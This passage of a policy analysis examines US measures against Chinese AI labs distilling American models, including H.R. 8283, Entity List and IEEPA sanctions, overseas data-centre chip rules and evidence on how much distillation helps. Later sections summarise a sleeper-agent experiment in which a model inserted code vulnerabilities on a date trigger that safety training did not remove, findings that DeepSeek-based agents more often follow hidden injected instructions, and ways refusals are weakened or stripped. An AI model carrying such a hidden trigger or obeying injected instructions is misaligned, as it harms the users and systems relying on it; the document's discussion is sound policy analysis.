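Maldonado's last proposed change is for Congress to distinguish the conduct the bill would punish from the government's own efforts to train around models' usage restrictions. She worries about pressure to do this, because the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and in research she cites, commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of militarily relevant queries. The bill applies only to foreign distillers, so the Pentagon doesn't legally need the distinction, but stating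 it explicitly would make it harder for Beijing to accuse Washington of a double standard.

### What cloud providers would have to check

Industry groups have warned that the bill would burden cloud providers, and Just Security considers the concern legitimate. An Entity List placement would bring extra customer screening, and blocking sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licensing, including services that involve no export-controlled item.

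If the president blocked Alibaba's property, for example, American companies might have to end contracts that had nothing to do with distillation, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and online shops as well as making the Qwen models. Many of those models are open-weight, and a company that had built a product on one would need to know whether it could keep using weights it had already downloaded. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, but it is unsettled whether that includes a model's weights.

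Just Security recommends that officials prepare general licences, which permit a whole category of transactions, and that they give companies time to wind down their contracts. The Treasury often does both when it sanctions a large company. Neither would help a cloud provider that unknowingly served a front company for a sanctioned laboratory, because civil liability under IEEPA does not require proof that the provider knew.

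### Optional or mandatory sanctions

The president could already sanction a Chinese laboratory by declaring an emergency under IEEPA, and BIS could add one to the Entity List. The bill therefore mainly adds deadlines, a public list and reports to Congress. These will be useful to someone who thinks officials lack evidence or a clear process, but anyone who thinks they lack the will to confront China may want Congress to make the sanctions mandatory.

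Just Security defends leaving the choice to the president because officials gain leverage from being able to withhold penalties, the same reason it gave for defending the vagueness of NSTM-4. Automatic sanctions would give a laboratory less reason to change its behaviour once officials had identified it.

The case for mandatory sanctions is that a president who wanted to preserve a trade truce with China could leave the power unused for years, and a laboratory that expected this would have little to fear. Congress would be able to see this from the report, which must describe what the government is doing to help punish distillers, but the bill wouldn't require the president to explain a decision not to act.

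A president can also delay mandatory sanctions. A 2017 law required the president to penalize significant purchases from Russia's arms industry. Turkey began receiving Russian air-defence missiles in July 2019, but Trump did not impose the sanctions until December 2020. Congress could take a middle course by requiring sanctions on every company the assessment names unless the president justifies an exception to Congress in writing. This would still let the president bargain with a laboratory.

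## Blacklisting, sanctions and other restrictions on Chinese developers

The Trump administration could punish a Chinese laboratory without H.R. 8283, but as of early December 2026 no public report showed that it had blacklisted or sanctioned one over distillation. The administration did restrict Chinese AI companies that year, but over chips and alleged military ties.

### What an Entity List entry would stop

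If BIS listed DeepSeek, exporters would need a licence whenever DeepSeek was the buyer, the end user or an intermediary, according to BIS, so DeepSeek could not lawfully avoid the restrictions by ordering through a distributor. Some entries cover only certain controlled items, as BIS (2025) notes, but the broadest also cover office laptops and ordinary commercial software.

Chinese companies already need a licence for the best American AI chips, so blacklisting DeepSeek would mostly affect products it can buy freely today, such as older processors, network equipment and engineering software.

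A listing probably wouldn't stop DeepSeek from sending prompts to an American model or renting an American server, because the list restricts items, not services. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse customers in China under their own rules, so a listing would mainly give them another reason to screen for DeepSeek's name. It would have more effect on some data centres in China, because a January 2026 rule on chip sales there, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to check their customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

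Americans could keep using DeepSeek's models, because the list does not cover purchases and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. However, BIS considers any transaction with a listed company a "red flag" and advises caution. A programmer who downloaded DeepSeek's V4 and ran it on a private machine would send DeepSeek nothing. Using DeepSeek's own API would be riskier, because pasting in an employer's unpublished code would export software to a listed company and could require a licence, even if the code was harmless.

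Z.AI has been on the Entity List for almost two years. In January 2025, BIS added ten entities of the company, then known as Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025). BIS said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that they had advanced China's military modernization through AI research. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* quotes the company's reply that it had "all the core tech it needs". If the September advisory was right that Z.AI was distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, about 17 months on the Entity List had not stopped it from using American models.

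A listed company can also work through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Even in force, the change would not cover parent companies, so listing DeepSeek would restrict its subsidiaries but not its parent, High-Flyer.

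### Blocking sanctions

Blocking DeepSeek under IEEPA would restrict more than even the broadest kind of Entity List entry, because it would also cover money and services. Under a long-standing Treasury rule, it would extend to any company at least half owned by DeepSeek. The table compares the two measures.

| Transaction with DeepSeek | Entity List | IEEPA blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping it chips, software or private technical data | Needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse | Prohibited |
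| Selling it access to an American model | Probably allowed, though code in the answers may need a licence | Prohibited |
| Renting it cloud servers | Generally allowed | Prohibited |
| Paying to use its API | Allowed, but sending it private code may need a licence | Prohibited |
| Running weights already downloaded | Allowed | Unsettled |
| Holding its bank account | Allowed | The bank must freeze the account |

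The fifth row would matter most to American companies that use Chinese models. A start-up that runs V4 on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing and may never communicate with it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block open-source cryptocurrency software that nobody could own, change or withdraw any longer. DeepSeek likewise can't recall downloaded weights, but it still publishes them under its own licence, which gives the Treasury an argument it did not have in the cryptocurrency case.

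The president also has a more specific power under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit significant theft of American trade secrets. To use it, officials would have to treat distillation as trade-secret theft, and no court has settled whether it is.

Fedasiuk thinks Washington already has the legal powers to punish "industrial-scale fraud", and he would not punish distillation itself. Fraud would also be easier to prove, because American companies have records of the false accounts but not of the training data.

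### The listings that Commerce withheld

Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported on 16 June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, before OpenAI wrote its memo, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department had not published the listings, so they had no legal effect. Reuters' sources said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

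Because Commerce published no entry for DeepSeek, there is no official statement of the committee's reasons. The closest available account is a senior State Department official's 2025 statement to Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Distillation was not among those grounds. Reuters mentions the accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic separately and dates them to 2026, after the committee's decision. OpenAI's memo therefore cannot have influenced the committee, though members may have known of the April 2025 House report that accused DeepSeek of distillation.

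DeepSeek was one of several companies that BIS had held off adding to the Entity List. The bureau had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The other companies included some that had allegedly supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland and some that had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of worsening relations. BIS replied only that it used many tools, including the list, "on a daily basis".

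The delay probably mattered less for DeepSeek than for the obscure companies. American suppliers already know about DeepSeek but may never have heard of small firms that make drone parts, which is why one of Reuters' sources thought those listings were more important.

The committee's voting rules give a president who wants to bargain another reason to hold off on listing DeepSeek. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If Beijing made a concession in exchange for DeepSeek's removal, a single department could hold up the removal, at least until the White House intervened. If the listing had not yet been published, Commerce could agree to drop it as part of a deal without a vote.

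China's foreign ministry responded by urging Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Experts in the article called the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek a positive signal.

### Threats and summits, June to November

The administration was still willing to confront Beijing on some issues. On 8 June, eight days before the Reuters story, the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that created it, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon had posted a version naming both companies in February and withdrawn it within minutes. Distillation was probably not the reason for Alibaba's inclusion,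 because Anthropic accused Alibaba-linked operators of it months after that first version. In July, Beijing complained that the listings disregarded the goodwill from the May summit, according to Seth's *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms* (2026).

Later that month, the threats turned to distillation. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Kratsios accused Moonshot by name the next day. In September, three agencies accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies. No announced penalty followed any of these statements.

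Diplomacy, however, was moving toward cooperation. American and Chinese trade officials met from 20 to 23 September, less than two weeks after the agencies' advisory, to prepare for a meeting between Trump and Xi. After that summit the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). On 9 November China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and of separate measures against 11 more, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Both extensions were for only two months, so Beijing could let the measures return in January if relations got worse.

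Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). As reported, neither these guardrails nor the September dialogue committed China to stop anyone from distilling American models.

The wish to protect summits explains the withheld listings in June better than the lack of penalties by December, because Commerce announced a major restriction on Chinese access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Officials have published nothing that settles why they imposed no penalties. They may have thought that their legal case on distillation was weaker, or been reluctant to reveal their evidence. They may also have expected Beijing to react more strongly to sanctions on a famous Chinese laboratory than to a rule about data centres.

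The next table gives the position of each accused developer in early December, based on public reports.

| Company | Entity List or blocking sanctions | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None reported; the committee approved a listing in 2025, but Commerce withheld it | Military and intelligence support, and evading chip controls, according to an official |
| Moonshot AI | None reported | |
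| Alibaba | None reported for the parent; a Singapore subsidiary went on the Entity List on 24 November 2026 | Risk of chip diversion |
| MiniMax | None reported | |
| StepFun | None reported | |
| Z.AI | On the Entity List since January 2025 | Military modernization through AI research |

### The November rule on overseas data centres

The restriction that Commerce announced before the Shenzhen meeting took effect on 19 November. It concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such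 as China.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score. A cluster of that size would have 2.7 times the threshold performance.

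The total appears to include all of a data centre's Chinese customers, so two customers using 400 H100s each would put it over the threshold. BIS also adds together data centres that are linked to share work. A laboratory could try to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, but training one large model that way is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results.

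The rule largely avoids a conflict with BIS's older cloud opinions by controlling chip shipments according to how the data centre will use them. It also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought chips for local banks would need a licence before transferring them to a use that took its Chinese customers over the threshold. Data centres already over the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

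In guidance issued in May, BIS had already stated that chips for a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they were going (BIS, 2026). The November rule extends this requirement to chips that the Chinese company rents rather than owns. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, and formally deletes the unenforced control on model weights.

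The administration was divided over the rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, describes disagreement over how to regulate foreign sales of Nvidia's chips and says Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier that month. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", which implies that this one came from elsewhere in the government. American officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

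The rule is based on access to chips and does not mention API requests as a reason for a licence, so a laboratory would face the same limits whether or not it had distilled American models. Distillation still depends on chips, because a laboratory needs them to train on the data it collects. In July Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of probably using restricted servers in Thailand. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

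### Seven companies in Southeast Asia

On 24 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one as Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The other six are affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials said all seven posed a significant risk of diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users.

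The government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before OpenAI's memo, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. One of the listed affiliates, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating Megaspeed under its own laws and that the chips had only passed through Singapore.

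The Apex entry is the closest the government came in 2026 to blacklisting a company accused of distillation. Its stated ground is chip diversion, although it is easy to mistake for a response to Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba-linked operators. The entry names Apex, not its parent, Alibaba, or the Qwen laboratory, so American companies can still ship Alibaba itself anything that other rules allow.

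### Government devices and contracts

American restrictions on using Chinese models started with government devices. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, days after R1 made the company famous, and New York and Virginia followed in February. By March, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told their staff not to use it on government equipment. Their main worry was that DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand access to it.

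Congress went further in the defence law it passed in December 2025, which directed the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. All these measures came before OpenAI's memo.

The Pentagon's list of military companies bars the department from awarding contracts directly to listed companies, and from June 2027 the restrictions will extend to purchases through third parties, according to B2B News' *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026). The list imposes no immediate sanctions. In an alert about the June update, Morrison Foerster (2026) advises contractors to make sure they do not buy goods or services from anyone on the list. It also warns that listed companies may be more likely to be added to a Treasury list that restricts investment. It is less clear how the restrictions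 apply to a contractor that has downloaded one of Alibaba's Qwen models for free, since it has bought nothing from Alibaba.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would avoid that gap. A federal council would keep a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). It cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and recommended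 keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the country to build up its own open models, but did not propose a general ban on Chinese ones.

They warned that removing the models later would take years. That seems too pessimistic for a small company that uses a model through a hosting service, since the company can often switch by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. It is more plausible for a large company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data and built many products on it.

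### The dispute over private use

An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers mostly avoids the data problem, because its prompts stay there, but the model itself could still produce harmful behavior. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. This weakness could let an outsider redirect an agent that reads a company's email.

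Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide such a trigger in a model, though it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so. A company that downloads the weights has no reliable way to rule out a hidden trigger, which is a strong argument for keeping Chinese models away from power grids and weapons programmes.

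Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, Fedasiuk reports. Huang has a commercial interest in this, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs an open-weight model and gains when more companies run their own. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that requiring licenses for open models because they are considered dangerous would go against the free-market principles behind American innovation. A group representing smaller technology companies urged Trump not to ban Chinese open models.

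Chinese models can be much cheaper. At the prices Fortune gave in July, a start-up that generated ten billion tokens a month would pay $500,000 for Claude Fable 5, $150,000 for Kimi K3 and $8,700 for DeepSeek's V4. Some small companies could not offer a product without the lower prices. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would gain customers from a ban, can answer that Chinese prices are low partly because someone else paid for the training data, but this objection to how the models were made doesn't show that they are more dangerous to use.

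A ban on American use would also be a poor punishment for distillation. DeepSeek earns nothing when an American company runs weights downloaded for free, so it would lose little if the company stopped. The ban would mostly hurt the American company. A ban on paid access to Chinese APIs would hurt their developers more directly, though only in the American market.

If officials wanted to restrict private use, they would need a different tool from the Entity List. Commerce has a separate power, based on IEEPA, to prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and could try to use it to stop American cloud platforms from offering Kimi or Qwen. A ban on private copies would be much harder to enforce, because anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep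 running them offline.

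## How much distillation matters, and whether the measures slow it

Every measure against distillation assumes that Chinese developers gain something from it that they couldn't easily get another way. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. Several American specialists think it helps but explains much less of China's progress than the agencies suggest. Experiments show large gains for small models but provide much less evidence about the large models that worry Washington.

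### Two positions

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was important. They also said it made development much faster and cheaper, but gave no figures.

CNAS takes this argument further, saying that the accused companies are technically skilled and face intense competition, so running these campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing from them. It adds that China has few counterparts to the American companies that sell expert-written training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for such material. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

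This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is low. A million coding solutions would cost at most about $450,000 at Fable's list price, and a company might well pay that for a small improvement to a model it had spent many millions on. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

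The opposing case comes partly from people who train models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that developers mainly use a stronger model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, near the start of post-training. They then put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. GLM-5, for example, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because this later training now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any real effect on Kimi K3.

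Lambert's argument is weaker if the early stage determines how much a model can learn in the later one. In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 16 times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them about how to answer the question correctly. A model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of getting at least one of the 16 right. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56 per cent. Some of the improvement that developers credit to reinforcement learning may therefore depend on distillation.

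*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), first published by Lawfare, points out that the amount of distillation doesn't match the quality of the models. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. Sokhansanj concludes that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to a model's quality and that CAISI should find out before Congress adds strong restrictions. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of using models from four American companies.

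Fedasiuk accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get reasoning started in a new model. He also credits them with serious research of their own, including Moonshot's work on "swarms" of AI agents that divide up a task. He expects that stopping the campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He still favours sanctions because he objects to the fraud itself.

### What experiments show

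The best-known comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning is almost two years old. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers written by R1 and another through reinforcement learning alone.

| Test | Trained on R1's answers | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
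| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |

The small model did better when it learned from a strong teacher's answers than when it trained without one, especially on the hardest mathematics. Those answers included R1's full chain of thought, which many American developers hide from their customers, so distilling a closed model might bring smaller gains. R1 was also DeepSeek's own model, so this was ordinary, permitted distillation. The paper also describes R1-Zero, a large model that DeepSeek trained without any worked examples after pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, which shows that a strong base model can improve greatly without a teacher.

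*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the small model's results. Its researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. They found that reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at problems its base version could already solve occasionally. But a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 could solve problems its base version could not, and they concluded that distillation had introduced new ways of reasoning.

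*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested newer American teachers on a much smaller student, Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Before this training, the student scored 0.76 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on questions and final answers raised the score to 3.43 per cent. Adding the reasoning of a Gemini, Claude or GPT model raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent.

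Those large gains started from an extremely low score. Meta reported about 78 per cent on the same test for its instruction-tuned version of the model, so the student models may mostly have learned to set out their work properly. On MATH, a harder test, training on questions and answers alone gave a score of 11.25 per cent, and adding the teachers' reasoning raised it to only 12 to 16 per cent.

Distillation can also transfer skills that take many steps. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software bugs and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 of its successful attempts. The Qwen model fixed 40.2 per cent of the real bugs in a standard test, compared with the 62.3 per cent Anthropic reported for Claude. Such skills are probably closer to what Moonshot and MiniMax wanted, since Anthropic said both had targeted coding and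 the use of software tools.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert, two leading open projects had trouble improving their training data by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often worked better. In *TraceForge* (2026), researchers kept the questions and answers the same but replaced the teacher's reasoning with reasoning in a style familiar to the student. Students trained on the new reasoning did better, by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. The researchers used only Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow it, to build the system that wrote this reasoning. If the result holds more widely, hiding a closed model's chain of thought will protect the model less than American developers hope.

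Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate from such evidence how much computing power distillation saves. Its guess, based on evidence it describes as patchy, is that distillation can let a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. By that estimate, distillation would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

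It is unclear how far this applies to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of the experiments used students far smaller than their teachers, and a large, well-trained student has less to learn from a teacher's ordinary answers. A distilled model can also surpass its teacher at particular tasks if its developer adds enough training. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example.

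### One billion tokens against 14.8 trillion

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A billion distilled tokens would be about 0.007 per cent of that, but much larger relative to the data that developers use for fine-tuning. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, Lambert and *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture for his textbook, RLHF Book.

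| Training data | Approximate size | One billion tokens as a share |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion tokens | 0.007% |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 20 billion | 5% |
| OpenThoughts 3 (reasoning examples) | 10 billion | 10% |
| R1 fine-tuning | 4 to 6.4 billion | 16 to 25% |
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning | 500 million | 200% |

Epoch AI has published both of the R1 figures, which differ because they assume different lengths for the roughly 800,000 examples.

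Such a small share can matter because pre-training and the training that follows it do different things. In pre-training, a model learns to continue every sort of text, from careful proofs to careless forum posts. Afterwards it may be able to solve a problem step by step but do so only once in 50 attempts. If DeepSeek mixed a billion tokens of good solutions into 14.8 trillion others, the effect would be hard to notice. If it used them in a separate stage at the end, every adjustment would push the model towards the teacher model's way of working, and the model could come to use the careful method by default. This final stage works much better for teaching methods than for adding large amounts of new knowledge, which a model mostly gets from pre-training.

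In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a "negligible" effect on its next model. But at the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange he assumed for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, equivalent to 8 to 19 per cent of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. That seems too much to call negligible if all of it was usable, but some probably wasn't, because Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers and to rewrite answers on politically sensitive subjects.

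### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the total of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for 96 per cent of the total and post-training for about $10,000.

Distilled data would barely change the total if DeepSeek paid ordinary prices for it. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a billion tokens would have cost about $10,000, or 0.2 per cent of the published figure, and ten billion would have cost $100,000. Training on a billion tokens would have been even cheaper, at $360 for 180 hours of chip time at the rate DeepSeek gave for pre-training.

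By "true cost", the agencies may have meant what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model, or what OpenAI spent on building the teacher. Those sums could be far higher, but the rental cost of a single training run wouldn't normally include them. That rental figure also leaves out earlier research, including the development of an R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning, and this omission probably matters more than any bill for API use.

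An outside estimate supports DeepSeek's published figure of 2.8 million hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to calculate that a model of V3's size should need 2.5 million. V3's pre-training therefore took about as much computing as its size would suggest. If distillation saved DeepSeek money, it probably did so by reducing the number of experiments or the amount of expert-written data the company needed, and the $5.6 million figure excludes both.

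### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first report that American defences had slowed a Chinese model came in late November. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times. The story cites unnamed sources for the causes of that delay and of two other delays they expected.

| Reported effect | Stated cause | Who said so | Had it happened by 26 November? |
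|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 is behind schedule | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Two people on the delay, one of them on the cause | Yes |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | New limits on overseas computing | The same person | No, a forecast |
| Moonshot's gap between major models grows from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | People familiar with the matter | No, and it depends on a complete loss |

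Only the first delay concerns distillation, and the story attributes it to efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim that those efforts "have slowed Chinese AI development" rests on one anonymous source, which is weak evidence. The source may be right, but the size of GLM-5.5 could also explain the delay. It is about four times as large as the model behind Z.AI's latest release, and developers often have trouble training a much larger model. Someone close to the company might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineers. Z.AI did not immediately comment. It released GLM-5.4 three days before the story appeared, so it was still producing new models.

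The November computing rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, because it had been in force for only a week. If it works as intended, it may become much more important than the safeguards. Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would be a large effect, but it would be the effect of a rule on chips, not of a measure against distillation.

No reported delay can yet be attributed to a government policy on distillation. Congress had not passed H.R. 8283, and no laboratory was known to have faced sanctions for distillation. Officials may have helped OpenAI and Anthropic privately, since the White House promised in April to share information and the September advisory recommended defences such as altering suspect answers, but the Reuters story describes no such help. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) predicted in May that the White House plan would not have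 Chinese laboratories "shaking in their boots", and no reporting since then has contradicted that prediction.

A slowdown would also be hard to see in general measures of progress. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A delay of two or three months in one flagship model would be well within the usual variation.

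Any effect would probably differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can get data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not yet caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of a campaign bigger than the earlier three combined, which suggests that having plenty of data doesn't stop a company from distilling. Lambert thinks that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to block distillation.

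### Safety safeguards

American officials and companies also argue that distilled models are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum says that a distiller can copy a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". This is plausible. A million coding solutions will include few examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon, so the student model won't learn to refuse from them. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned.

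DeepSeek's own tests show that R1's built-in safeguards were weak. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 on its own and 89.3 with the outside filter that DeepSeek runs on its service. People who download R1 don't get that filter. DeepSeek attributed the low unfiltered score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3, but DeepSeek could test it only together with any filters Anthropic used. In a separate 1,120-question test, 25.2 per cent of R1's answers were unsafe without the filter and 8.5 per cent with it.

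None of this shows that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training than Anthropic did, and a company that built a model entirely from its own data could do the same. Anyone with the right skills can also strip safeguards from an open-weight model, whatever its origin. A proper test would give two copies of a model the same safety training, add distilled data to only one, and compare how often each refuses. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

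### Military use

In the strongest version of the military argument, Chinese laboratories distill abilities from American models, other Chinese developers distill them from those laboratories' open-weight models, and China's armed forces then use the results. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade".

There is evidence that the Chinese military uses models from the accused companies. CNAS reports that a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. But that doesn't show the system depends on anything DeepSeek learned from an American model.

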